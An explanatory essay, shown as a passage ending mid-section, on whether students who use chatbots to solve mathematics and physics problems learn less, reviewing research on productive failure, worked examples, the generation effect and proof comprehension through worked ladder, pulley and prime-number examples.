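# Does using a language model to save effort impair the learning of mathematics and physics?

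## The argument that effort is needed, and how learning is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request. Chatbots built on such models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can now solve almost any problem from a school or undergraduate course in mathematics or physics. Many students use them for homework, and teachers and researchers disagree about how this affects learning. Many think that understanding comes from the effort of trying a problem, getting stuck and finding a way out, so a student who lets a model do the work gets little more than the answer. Others think that chatbots should help because they can explain something as often as a student needs.

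A student has a homework problem about a five-metre ladder leaning against a wall. The foot slides outwards at one metre per second, and she has to find how fast the top is falling when the foot is three metres from the wall. Working alone, she draws the triangle, writes x² + y² = 25, substitutes x = 3 straight away and gets y = 4, which is the height of the top, not its speed. After some minutes she sees that fixing x treats the ladder as stationary. She goes back, differentiates while x and y can still vary, gets x·x′ + y·y′ = 0, and only then substitutes the numbers. The top is falling at 0.75 metres per second. Suppose instead that she photographs the problem and a chatbot sends back the same steps in the right order. She reads them, agrees with each and copies them out.

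Both versions of the student earn full marks on the homework. A week later, on a quiz question about how fast water rises in a cone-shaped tank, they may do very differently if only one of them learned why the numbers go in last. She could have learned this in ten seconds by asking the chatbot why x = 3 cannot go in at the start, or she could have worked alone, got stuck at y = 4 and given up without learning anything. Her teacher cannot tell from the homework what she learned.

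### The five premises

*Productive friction* is difficulty that makes the learner do the thinking that leads to understanding, as opposed to difficulty that only wastes time. The student's trouble with x = 3 is a fair example of productive friction. Teachers do not always distinguish the two. Ippolito (2026), in *Does Education Really Require the F-Word?*, complains of classroom obstacles that are "unexamined traditions or accidents of history", such as software that students must master for one course and never use again. The physicist John Wu, in *Learning with LLMs* (2025), gives an example closer to research, in which a learner who wants to understand how neural networks train spends the day fighting with software installation. Wu considers this a roadblock that a model may as well clear away.

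The argument against saving effort concerns the productive kind only. Taken apart, it has five premises:

1. Deep understanding is something the learner must build.
2. Building it takes particular activities, such as attempting problems, recalling what one knows and reconstructing proofs.
3. A language model lets the learner skip those activities and still hand in the answer.
4. In practice, many learners do skip them.
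5. Nothing else these learners do makes up the loss.

Someone can accept four of these and still reject the conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

The least disputed premise is that understanding has to be built. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) treats understanding as a set of abilities, so that saying a student understands complex analysis means saying which problems she can solve and which theorems she can apply correctly. If this is right, researchers can test for understanding by setting tasks that require those abilities. The paper also quotes Poincaré, who observed that a reader can check every step of a proof and still want to know why the steps come in that order. *The Branch and the Wish* (Vishnoi) describes, from a mathematician's experience, staying confused long enough to build an internal map. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls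 theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. But the premise doesn't rule out learning from someone else's explanation, since a student who works through one carefully is building something too.

Much of the argument rests on the claim that learning requires particular activities. The fullest recent statement of this claim comes from Heiss (2026), a teacher of data analysis, in *AI for Me, Not (Yet) for Thee?*. Drawing on the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, he emphasizes retrieval (pulling knowledge out of memory) and generation (producing an answer oneself), and notes that a student who pastes a problem set into a chatbot does neither. He borrows the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of using ChatGPT for assignments to taking a forklift into the weight room. In the 1960s, by contrast, the psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted "programmed instruction",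 a sequence of small steps designed so that learners would seldom make mistakes. Psychologists can settle such disagreements without any AI, by giving two groups the same material and the same time but different things to do with it. The claim that learning requires particular activities fails wherever students who read a solution learn as much as those who attempt the problem first.

It is now hard to doubt that a language model lets learners skip the work. Heiss uploaded a problem set from his own course to the chatbot Claude, which got about 90% of it right on the first try and needed one more prompt to finish. Setting harder problems does little to prevent this, since, as Collas notes, models have begun to solve long-open research problems for a few thousand dollars. But skipping the work is harder for a student who has only a *guided tutor*, a language model set up to give hints and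 ask questions while withholding full solutions.

The first evidence on whether many learners skip the work came from teachers. For the CoTinker project, described in *Productive Friction*, researchers at Aarhus University interviewed educators in physics, mathematics and other subjects, who repeatedly told them of students who hand a task to a chatbot and accept the answer without engaging with the reasoning. Heiss reports that most of his students' final projects consisted entirely of generated code, although he had pleaded with them to avoid it. These impressions are useful, but a teacher notices a copied assignment far more readily than a student who asked a model to find a sign error. Records of students' conversations with models are better evidence, and they let researchers count *answer-seeking use*, meaning requests for the solution rather than a hint or an explanation.

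The last premise is the easiest to overlook. A model may take away some useful work but give back quick feedback, an explanation fitted to the student's own question, or time for more problems. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, accept that handing part of a task to a model can free working memory, the small store in which a person holds whatever they are thinking about, but they doubt that students generally use the freed capacity on the material. Only measurement can show whether students learn more or less overall. Some students practise with the model, others without, and all of them then take the same test on their own. If the two groups score the same, the students with the model may have skipped no useful work, or they may have skipped a lot and made up for it in other ways. Studies that collect chat records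 as well as test scores can help distinguish these cases.

### Performance, learning and offloading

Long before chatbots, psychologists distinguished performance, such as good homework, from lasting learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines *performance* as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can see during or just after practice, and *learning* as the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe *retention* as keeping knowledge and skill over weeks, months or years. *Transfer* is applying them to situations unlike those of the training. The student with the ladder would show retention by solving another ladder problem in a month's time, and transfer by solving the water tank problem.

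Students can perform better during practice but learn less. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which people learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. One group practised in blocks, with four problems on one solid and then four on the next, while the other did the same problems in mixed order. The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more on a test a week later. This is probably because the blocked group didn't have to decide which formula to use during practice, but did on the test.

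Even a test taken without help can mislead if it comes too soon after study. In another experiment in the same review, people read short prose passages and then either reread them or tried to write down what they remembered, with no feedback. The rereaders recalled more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves recalled more after two days and after a week. Researchers also can't rely on learners to judge what works. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates judged cramming better than spacing out the same study, although a century of evidence favors spacing.

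The learners in these experiments did their own practice, but when someone practices with a chatbot, the score partly measures the chatbot. *Assisted performance* is how well someone does a task while the model is available, and it can rise a great deal while the person learns nothing. An *unassisted test*, taken without the model, avoids this problem, preferably if it is repeated after some days and includes some new kinds of problems.

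People have always used outside aids to save mental effort, and a student who gives a problem to a chatbot is doing the same. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. In the broader sense that matters for study, the term means handing a mental task to an outside aid such as paper, a calculator or a language model. People offload more when a task is demanding and when they doubt their own ability, according to the review's highlights in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, and those doubts can be mistaken. Offloading isn't bad for learning in itself. A physics student who uses a calculator to take a square root doesn't miss any physics. It becomes a problem when she hands over the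 task she was supposed to be learning. Because a language model can do every part of an exercise, the student has to choose which parts to hand over, and she is the person least able to judge.

Some educators object to the unassisted test. Cardoso-Silva (2026), in *The Wrong Test*, draws on the psychologists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz, who argued that testing students alone with a problem misses much of what education does. They asked fifth graders and college students to plan the recovery of the bald eagle, and both groups produced poor plans. But when asked what they would need to find out, the children wanted to know how big eagles are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and past threats. Schooling had prepared the older group to learn more, which their plans had not shown. A flat test score therefore does not prove that nothing changed. But anyone defending answer-seeking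 use would still have to show that copying solutions prepares students to ask better questions. The unassisted test is still the most direct measure available of what a student has learned.

### Fair comparisons and the size of an effect

A test also needs a comparison. If heavy chatbot users do worse in an exam, the chatbot may have impaired their learning, or weaker students may use it more. An *observational study* records what people chose to do, so researchers must account for the second possibility, for instance by comparing the same course before and after ChatGPT appeared. In a *randomized trial*, researchers randomly assign participants to use the model or to join a *control group* without it, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance.

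Randomizing students does not isolate the effect of a chatbot if the groups then differ in several ways. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, ask whether both groups had the same teaching methods, the same practice on the kind of task in the test, and the same time. They give the example of a study in which one group can look things up with ChatGPT while the other solves problems with no resources. If the first group learns more, the cause may be ChatGPT or just having help of any kind. Such a difference between the groups is called a *confound*. A confound can also make a chatbot look harmless, for example if the control group has full solutions at the back of the textbook and can skip the work just as easily.

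Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the *effect size* in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and

effect size = (average of the model group − average of the control group) ÷ SD.

Suppose that exam marks have a standard deviation (SD) of 15, and that the control group averages 60 and the model group 63. The effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD. If marks follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.5 SD would move the student to about the 69th. A negative effect means that the model group did worse. One weakness of this scale is that the same three marks count as a larger effect among students of similar ability, because their marks vary less.

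With 30 students in each group, chance differences between the groups can easily shift a trial's result by half a standard deviation (SD) either way, which is too much to distinguish a gain of 0.2 SD from a loss of 0.2 SD. With 400 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.14 SD. The margin is wider if researchers assign whole classes rather than individual students, because classmates share a teacher and resemble one another. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small trial therefore does not rule out a sizeable harm or benefit.

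### From intuition to measurement

The intuition that learning requires effort is older than language models. A writer for Times Higher Education traces the phrase "productive struggle" to Hiroko Warshauer's research on secondary-school mathematics. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, students could avoid that struggle more easily. Cardoso-Silva, who teaches data science and programming at the London School of Economics, recalls early talk of the "death of the essay" and his own worry that ChatGPT could already write working code.

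Many of the studies that soon followed measured the wrong thing. Deng and colleagues pooled experiments published between December 2022 and August 2024 to ask whether ChatGPT enhances student learning. Cardoso-Silva points out that of the 51 studies behind their estimate for academic performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly ruled it out. Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, argue that interpreting such an effect requires an exact description of what the ChatGPT group did, an account of what the control group did, and an outcome that is a valid sign of learning. Only a small minority of the studies they audited had all three. When OpenAI launched a "study mode" in July 2025, its vice president of education told reporters that ChatGPT, when prompted to tutor, can significantly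 improve "academic performance". Stone (2025), in *How does AI affect how we learn?*, replied that robust research was moving far more slowly than the tools.

Later studies had better designs, including a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. In another careful experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it in a supervised room. They randomly assigned which students could use AI, then tested everyone without it, immediately and a week later. However, writing an essay is very different from solving the ladder problem, and students can hand over quite different kinds of thinking to AI in the two tasks.

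## When trying a problem first teaches more than reading its solution

The second premise is that understanding takes particular activities. In mathematics and physics, the disputed activity is usually attempting a problem. For about fifty years, researchers have compared this with reading the solution. Some comparisons favor attempting and others favor reading, depending a good deal on what the students already knew, what happened after the attempt and what the test required.

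### What an attempt does

In a standard mechanics problem, a 3 kg block sits on a frictionless table. A light string runs from it over a frictionless pulley at the table's edge to a hanging 2 kg block. The student has to find the acceleration of the blocks after release and the tension in the string, taking gravity as 10 m/s².

A student working unaided knows that force equals mass times acceleration and that only the string pulls the block along the table. The hanging block weighs 20 newtons, so she assumes that the string pulls with 20 newtons, divides by 3 kg and gets about 6.7 m/s², which looks plausible. If she then tries the same method with a 1 kg block on the table, she gets 20 m/s². That is twice the acceleration of free fall, but a falling block can't pull anything along faster than it would fall on its own. Looking again at the hanging block, she may notice that an upward pull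 of 20 newtons would balance its weight, so it would never start to move.

Even if she gets no further, she has recalled what she knows about forces, including a belief about tension that she probably didn't know she held, and has found a case where that belief fails. When her teacher then writes a separate equation for the hanging block, 20 − T = 2a, she already wants to know why the tension is not simply the weight, and the equation explains it. A student who never tried the problem may see the equation as just another line of algebra.

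That is the best case, however. Many students would never think of trying the 1 kg block. They would hand in 6.7 m/s², and if nobody corrected them, they would have practiced a mistake. So if this account is right, much of the benefit of an attempt depends on an explanation afterwards.

### Producing an answer compared with reading it

The simplest relevant experiments tested memory for words rather than mathematics. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave psychology students at the University of Toronto 100 cards to go through. Some students saw a word, the first letter of another word, and a rule, such as "rapid", "f" and "synonym", and had to come up with "fast". Others saw both words and read them aloud. In earlier studies, people had often made up their own words, and might have remembered them better only because they had picked easy ones. Giving the first letter avoided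 this problem, because nearly everyone produced the same word that the readers saw.

The students who had produced the words later recognized more of them, and with more confidence, than those who had read them. Slamecka and Graf repeated the result in four further experiments with different tests and called it the *generation effect*. In the last experiment, when shown one word of a rhyming pair, students recalled 68% of the partner words they had generated and 61% of those they had read. In another, the benefit applied only to the word the student produced, not to the word printed in full next to it.

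This evidence has limits. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that the effect looks larger than it is when the same person generates some items and reads others, as in four of the five Toronto experiments. More importantly, the students already knew the words they generated, such as "fast". Slamecka and Graf suggested that generating might just be a form of recall, which was already known to help memory in some cases. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extended the effect to multiplication, but a student who has never considered the forces on two connected blocks has much less to recall.

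Robert Bjork later called generation, mixed practice, self-testing and several other methods *desirable difficulties* because they make practice harder but improve learning. He added that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has enough background to overcome it, a condition people often leave out when they cite him.

### Failing first, then being taught

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, designed lessons called *productive failure*, in which students attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the method. They nearly always fail at first, and the teacher then explains the method by building on their attempts. *Productive Struggle is Misunderstood*, Dasey's commentary on this research, describes the best-known task. Students get a table of athletes' scores over several seasons and have to invent a measure of which athlete is most consistent. Their measures are usually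 rough. The teacher then introduces the standard deviation and relates it to their measures. On a test a day or two later, these students calculate standard deviations about as well as students who were taught first, but they are better at explaining the formula and applying the idea to a related problem.

Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 such studies in a 2021 meta-analysis. Across 166 comparisons, students who attempted problems before instruction did 0.36 SD better on conceptual understanding and transfer than students who had the instruction first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). This would move an average student to about the 64th percentile. For carrying out procedures, the difference was −0.03 SD, practically zero. Sinha told Tech & Learning, in *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, that either order works for learning to compute a standard deviation, but solving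 problems first works better for understanding why the steps lead to the answer.

In these studies, both groups got an explanation and solved problems, and in principle only the order differed. So the same teaching seems to do more for students who have already tried the problem, which doesn't mean that struggling is better than being taught. Students who received the method before the problem tended to plug the numbers into the formula straight away, and had no reason to think about what a good measure of consistency would be.

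The benefit was also larger when students produced several different solutions, worked in groups, and had a teacher who discussed their solutions instead of only presenting the correct one. A student who tries the pulley problem alone and then opens the answer key has few of these advantages. She would have to compare her answer of 20 newtons with the key's 12 newtons and work out for herself why they differ.

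The evidence has several weaknesses. Kapur was reviewing his own method, and the search covered only articles that cited his papers. About half of the comparisons randomly assigned students and changed only the order. In the others, researchers assigned whole classes, which sometimes also had different teachers or prompts. The randomized comparisons found smaller effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sinha and Kapur point out that the randomized lessons contained fewer of the features they consider essential to productive failure. That could explain the gap, but so could confounds in the classroom studies.

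The review also gives a much larger estimate, 0.87 SD, which is meant to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. This estimate is hard to accept because publication bias inflates the published average, so correcting for it should lower the number. The correction used only statistically significant results, so 0.87 probably describes the more successful studies rather than the whole set, and the 0.36 estimate is safer to use.

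Younger children, in second to fifth grade, did slightly better on average when instruction came first, perhaps because they knew too little that was relevant to the problem. Dasey adds that the tests usually came within a day or two, so there is little evidence here about long-term retention.

Results from a university course look better than those from the experiments, but they are harder to interpret. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), ETH Zurich's account of the research, describes a course in which students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did so, and their success rate was 20 percent higher than the historical average of 55%. But students who volunteer for extra work would probably have passed more often anyway.

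### The case for reading the solution

Not everyone in education accepts that struggle matters. *Myths That Undermine Maths Teaching* (Powell, Hughes and Peltier, 2022) lists the importance of productive struggle as one of seven myths, along with the belief that inquiry is the best way to learn. Much of the research behind this skepticism comes from the psychologist John Sweller, who developed *cognitive load theory*. According to this theory, a problem that takes up all of a student's working memory leaves none for learning from it.

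The pulley problem shows how this could happen. A beginner wants the acceleration, so she looks for a formula that contains it and finds F = ma. To find F, she looks for something that gives the tension, and she keeps working backwards from the goal in this way. Psychologists call this *means-ends analysis*. It can produce the right answer, but she has to keep the goal, the subgoals, the formulas and the numbers in mind at once. She may finish without noticing what kind of problem it was.

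Sweller thinks this is exactly what she needs to notice. Matuschak's notes on Sweller's *Cognitive load during problem solving* (1988) summarize the argument that expertise consists largely of *schemas*, mental structures that let a person recognize a problem as a familiar type and know which moves usually go with it. An experienced physicist sees two blocks and one string and immediately writes one equation for each block. According to Matuschak, the idea was partly inspired by research on chess, where strong players also seem to rely on a large store of familiar patterns.

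If schemas are the goal, it makes sense to show them directly. A *worked example* is a problem shown together with its full step-by-step solution, for study. For the blocks it might look like this:

1. The only horizontal force on the 3 kg block is the tension, so T = 3a.
2. The 2 kg block has its weight pulling it down and the tension pulling it up, so 20 − T = 2a.
3. The string doesn't stretch, so both blocks have the same acceleration. Adding the two equations gives 20 = 5a, so a = 4 m/s².
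4. The tension is T = 3 × 4 = 12 newtons.

The beginner can now put all of her attention on why there are two equations. She doesn't have to search for anything.

Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this idea with algebra in 1985. In their first experiment, more experienced students remembered equations better than beginners did and were better at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions, as one would expect if they had more schemas. In the other four experiments, some students solved a series of equations while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar equation. The students who studied examples finished the practice much faster. Afterwards they also solved equations more quickly and with fewer errors, but only when the equations had the same structure as the ones they had practiced.

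Later studies mostly agree that examples help. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues, 2023) covers 55 studies, from elementary school to university. Worked examples improved mathematics performance by 0.48 SD on average, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. According to the University of Delaware, the comparison was with more standard methods, such as solving practice problems. Correct examples worked better than incorrect ones, and it mattered little whether students used them to learn a skill or to practice it.

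This meta-analysis suggests that more thinking is not always better. Examples were less effective when researchers added prompts for *self-explanation*, which means saying in one's own words why each step holds. The prompts may have overloaded some students or taken time away from other examples. The result may not apply to proofs, whose purpose is to give the reasons.

The 0.48 for worked examples and the 0.36 for productive failure come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. In productive failure, the students who struggle get a full explanation soon after. In the typical worked-example study, the comparison group mainly solves problems, and may never see a good solution to the ones it got wrong. The tests also differ. Sweller and Cooper measured speed and accuracy on familiar types of equation, and Sinha and Kapur found no advantage for struggling first on this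 kind of procedural skill.

Neither result is strong evidence that students learn by copying answers from a chatbot. Sweller and Cooper's students read a solution and then had to solve a similar equation by themselves. A student who copies the four lines above and moves on to the next problem skips the second step.

### Why advanced students need less help

According to Likourezos and Kalyuga, there is overwhelming evidence that worked examples benefit novices, but the advantage reverses for learners who know more. Researchers call this the *expertise-reversal effect*. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covered 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from instruction with a lot of help, by about 0.5 SD, while those with a lot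 of prior knowledge learned more from instruction with little help, by about 0.4 SD.

Cognitive load theory has an explanation for this too. The beginner needs line 2 of the example because she has no schema that would produce it. A student who has solved twenty problems with strings and pulleys already knows that she needs one equation for each block. Reading this again takes up her attention and gives her no practice in choosing the step herself. Learning and the Brain also mentions motivation, since support makes novices feel more competent but may make experts feel that they have less freedom.

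"Novice" and "advanced" here describe a student's knowledge of a particular topic. A second-year physics student may be advanced in mechanics and a complete novice in quantum mechanics, and she may stop being a novice in a few weeks. A chatbot that writes out every step whenever asked therefore gives roughly the right help at the start of a topic and too much later on, and it leaves the student to judge when to stop asking.

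### Effort that does not lead to understanding

Students can also solve many problems without understanding much more. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, asked students in Korea how many physics problems they had solved. Their estimates ranged from 300 to 2,900 and averaged about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but many still had well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. The number of problems they had solved had little correlation with their conceptual understanding.

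To see how both can be true, suppose someone holds the block on the table still and then lets go. The tension in the string falls from 20 newtons to 12, because the hanging block can speed up downwards only if the string pulls up with less force than its weight. A student can solve hundreds of pulley problems by writing two equations and adding them, and still answer that the tension stays the same.

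The study relied on students' rough estimates of how many problems they had solved, and errors in those estimates would make a real correlation look weaker. All of the students had also solved at least 300 problems, so the first hundred may well have taught them something. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each additional textbook problem adds to understanding. If Kim and Pak are right, a student who gives some of these exercises to a chatbot may lose less understanding than her teachers fear, though she will lose practice with formulas.

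Like solving a thousand problems, watching a solution does not seem to make students think about the concepts. *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics* describes an experiment in which low-performing students in a university mechanics course watched an animated, narrated solution to a difficult rotation problem. Right afterwards, they tried a calculation that worked the same way and a conceptual question about the ideas behind it. Students who could do the calculation were no more likely to get the conceptual question right.

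James Hiebert and Douglas Grouws reached a similar view in a 2007 review of research on mathematics teaching. The newsletter Mathematical Musings quotes the review at length in *Something fun for a change*. Hiebert and Grouws separate skill (accurate, smooth and rapid execution of procedures) from conceptual understanding (the connections a student makes among facts, procedures and ideas). For skill, the research favors a fast pace, demonstrations by the teacher and a lot of practice without errors. For understanding, it matters that teachers and students talk explicitly about the concepts and that students struggle with important mathematics.

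Hiebert and Grouws defined struggle as effort "to figure something out that is not immediately apparent", and Warshauer adopts their definition. They excluded "needless frustration", problems that make no sense to the student or are out of reach, and simply practicing what a teacher has just demonstrated. Most of the traditional problems that Kim and Pak's students solved were probably practice of this last kind, so by this definition the students had worked hard but had not struggled very much.

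### How much help to give

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop computer tutors at Carnegie Mellon University, call the choice between giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*. Too much help lets the student avoid the thinking, and too little leaves her stuck or learning mistakes. *Assistance dilemma*, a page from their research center, LearnLab, calls it a central battleground of the "education wars". Koedinger and Aleven don't expect either giving or withholding help to prove best in every case, and they want researchers to measure how much help works best for a given goal and level of knowledge.

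How much help students should get is still an open research question, but some results from computer tutors suggest that a middle level is often best. In three studies, students who alternated between worked examples and problems with a tutor learned more efficiently than students who only solved problems with the tutor. The timing of help also matters. One tutor for propositional logic predicted when students were about to need help and gave them a hint then. On a later test, these students wrote shorter solutions in less time than students who had practiced without those hints.

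A teacher can find a middle level for the pulley problem by taking the worked example and removing a step. Line 1 stays, and the student has to fill in line 2, the equation for the hanging block:

1. The only horizontal force on the 3 kg block is the tension, so T = 3a.
2. For the 2 kg block: ______

The layout shows her that each block gets its own equation, so she doesn't have to search for a plan. But she still has to decide which forces act on the hanging block, which is where the student who worked unaided went wrong. If she believes the tension equals the weight, she will write T = 20, and her teacher can see the mistake at once and ask her why the block falls.

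Which line the teacher removes matters a lot. If she had removed line 4 instead, the student would only have to multiply 3 by 4. The teacher also has to hide lines 3 and 4 until the student has answered. Otherwise the student can subtract T = 3a from 20 = 5a and get the missing equation without thinking about forces. Once the student can fill in line 2, she can try a problem in which both blocks hang from the pulley and the teacher gives her neither equation.

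## Reconstructing a proof compared with reading one

If a teacher keeps removing lines from a worked example, students eventually have to write the whole solution themselves. University mathematics students can do the same on their own with a proof, by reading it until every line makes sense, then closing the book and trying to write it out. This takes much longer than reading, and it is tempting to skip when a chatbot will explain any line on request.

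### Euclid's proof and how to misread it

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many of them has four lines:

1. Take any finite list of primes, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
2. Let N = p₁·p₂·…·pₙ + 1.
3. Some prime q divides N, because every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.
4. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so q is not on the list.

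Every finite list therefore leaves out at least one prime, and no finite list can contain them all.

A reader can agree with all four lines and still come away believing that N itself is prime. The first few cases even support this. The lists that start at 2 and stop at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 give 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2311, which are all prime. But the next one gives

2·3·5·7·11·13 + 1 = 30031 = 59 × 509.

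Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies the primes on a finite list and adds 1. The belief that the result must be prime is false. The list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 gives 30031, which is 59 × 509. The proof still works because neither 59 nor 509 is on the list. If the list skips some primes, a smaller example disproves the belief. The list 3, 5 gives 16, whose only prime divisor is 2.

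Some versions of the proof make the mistake easier. They start by assuming that p₁, …, pₙ are all the primes. Then no prime divides N, so N would have to be prime itself, which is a contradiction because N is bigger than every prime on the list. The deduction that N is prime is valid but depends on a false assumption, so a student who remembers the deduction and forgets the assumption will wrongly believe that N is always prime.

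Suppose she closes the book and tries to rebuild the proof. She remembers that N is the product of the listed primes plus one, and that no prime on the list divides it. She writes "so N is prime" and asks herself why. Her reason would have to be that no smaller prime divides N, but she has checked only the listed ones. When the list stops at 13, N is 30031, and more than three thousand smaller primes are not on the list. If she notices this gap, she may also see that the proof only needs *some* prime to divide N. Line 3, which she had read without much interest, guarantees that.

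She could also write "so N is prime", feel satisfied and stop. Like the student who got 6.7 m/s² for the pulley, she would then need an outside check, such as the printed proof. But her mistake would at least be on paper, where she could compare it with the book, rather than only in her head, as it was while she was reading.

### What there is to understand in a proof

Mejía-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, divide the understanding of a proof into seven parts. Three of them concern particular terms and lines, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. For each part they suggest kinds of test question. For Euclid's proof, the questions could look like this:

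| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a prime divisor of N? | A prime that divides N without remainder |
| Justification of claims | Why does dividing N by p₁ leave remainder 1? | The product is a multiple of p₁, and N is one more |
| Logical structure | Which lines does line 4 rely on? | Line 2 for the remainder, line 3 for q |
| Main idea | What does the proof do, in one sentence? | It turns any finite list of primes into a number whose prime divisors are all missing from the list |
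| Modular structure | What is line 3 for? | Without it, N might have no prime divisor at all |
| Application to an example | What can q be for the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13? | 59 or 509 |
| General method | Could a similar argument show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4? | Yes, with a different N and one more step |

The student who thinks N is always prime could get most of these right. She would fail the question about the example and have trouble with the last one, which tests transfer.

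The primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 start with 3, 7, 11 and 19. To prove that there are infinitely many, take any finite list of them, multiply together all except 3, and let M be 4 times that product, plus 3. M also leaves remainder 3, so the proof is finished if M is prime. But M isn't always prime. The list 3, 7, 11, 19 gives M = 5855 = 5 × 1171, and 5 leaves remainder 1. The extra step is to notice that M is odd and that numbers with remainder 1 always multiply to a number with remainder 1, so at least one prime divisor of M must leave remainder 3. Here it is 1171, which can't be on the list because no listed prime divides M.

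Someone who believes such numbers are always prime would see no need for this step. She would probably also think, wrongly, that the same trick works for primes with remainder 1. It fails for 4·5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7, because both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3.

Mejía-Ramos and colleagues worry that students might answer some questions by matching symbols. They suggest replacing the number used in the proof with one that doesn't work and asking students why the argument fails. In Euclid's proof, a teacher could replace "+ 1" with "+ 2". The list 2, 3, 5 then gives 2 × 3 × 5 + 2 = 32, whose only prime divisor is already on the list. A student who has memorized the four lines can't explain this failure by reciting them.

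The mathematicians they consulted also mentioned recognizing where a proof stops being routine and seeing why the obvious approach fails, two kinds of understanding that are not among the seven. A student who gets stuck at "so N is prime" encounters both.

### Teaching students to explain each line

Reading a proof can be active. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, review evidence that students rarely spend more than two minutes judging an argument, and that some don't think it is their job to clear up their own confusion. The researchers suspected that many students could understand proofs but weren't reading them thoroughly, so they tried training students in self-explanation.

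The training took about twenty minutes. Students read instructions on computer slides to pick out the key ideas in each line and explain the line using earlier lines or things they already knew. They then saw an example and practiced on a short proof, without feedback. For line 4 of Euclid's proof, a good explanation would be that N is one more than a multiple of every prime on the list, by line 2. Paraphrasing the line or saying that it makes sense would not count.

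In the first experiment, 76 mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University in England either took the training or spent about as long reading a text about the history of right-angled triangles. All of them then studied the proof about primes with remainder 3, commented on it line by line, and took a comprehension test with the proof still in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 SD, which would move an average student to about the 83rd percentile. The trained students also gave about twice as many real explanations, 11.5 against 5.8.

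Part of this gain may have come from the commenting, since only the trained students knew what a useful comment was. In a second experiment, 28 students read silently while a camera tracked their eyes. The trained students again did better, scoring 7.56 out of 10 against 5.56, and looked back and forth between lines more often. Earlier research had found that professional mathematicians do this more than students.

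The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures. For 15 minutes, 53 first-year students worked through a self-explanation booklet while 54 others read about time management. Everyone then read a proof and answered questions on it, and the trained students scored 0.41 SD higher. Twenty days later, both groups answered questions on a different proof, and the trained students still scored 0.35 SD higher.

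The lecture results are a better guide to what a teacher can expect than the laboratory figure of 0.95. The later test used a new proof, so the students had kept a way of reading rather than the content of one proof, which is impressive for fifteen minutes' work. But the experiments don't show how well students remember a proof they have explained to themselves, or whether they can write it out alone.

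These results seem to conflict with the meta-analysis of worked examples, in which prompts for self-explanation made the examples less effective. Hodds and colleagues suggest that proofs might be different because almost every line follows logically from earlier ones or from known results, so there is a reason to find, and a competent student can tell when she has found it. The training they gave students was also general and didn't interrupt them with a prompt at each step.

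Self-explanation is somewhere between reading a proof and rebuilding it, because the student reads the lines in a book and works out the reasons for them. No one appears to have run a trial that compares either reading or self-explanation with rebuilding a proof from memory. The case for rebuilding rests on more general evidence, such as experiments in which students remembered prose better after trying to recall it, and on examples like 30031.

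### Explanations that someone else supplies

Before the training study, Lara Alcock had tried supplying the explanations herself. She made eight "e-Proofs" for a course in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Each displays a whole proof on a computer. On each screen, boxes, arrows and greyed-out text direct attention to one part of the proof, and students can listen as often as they like to a short recording of the lecturer explaining it. Students were enthusiastic, and the 38 who were surveyed gave an average rating of 25.5 out of 32.

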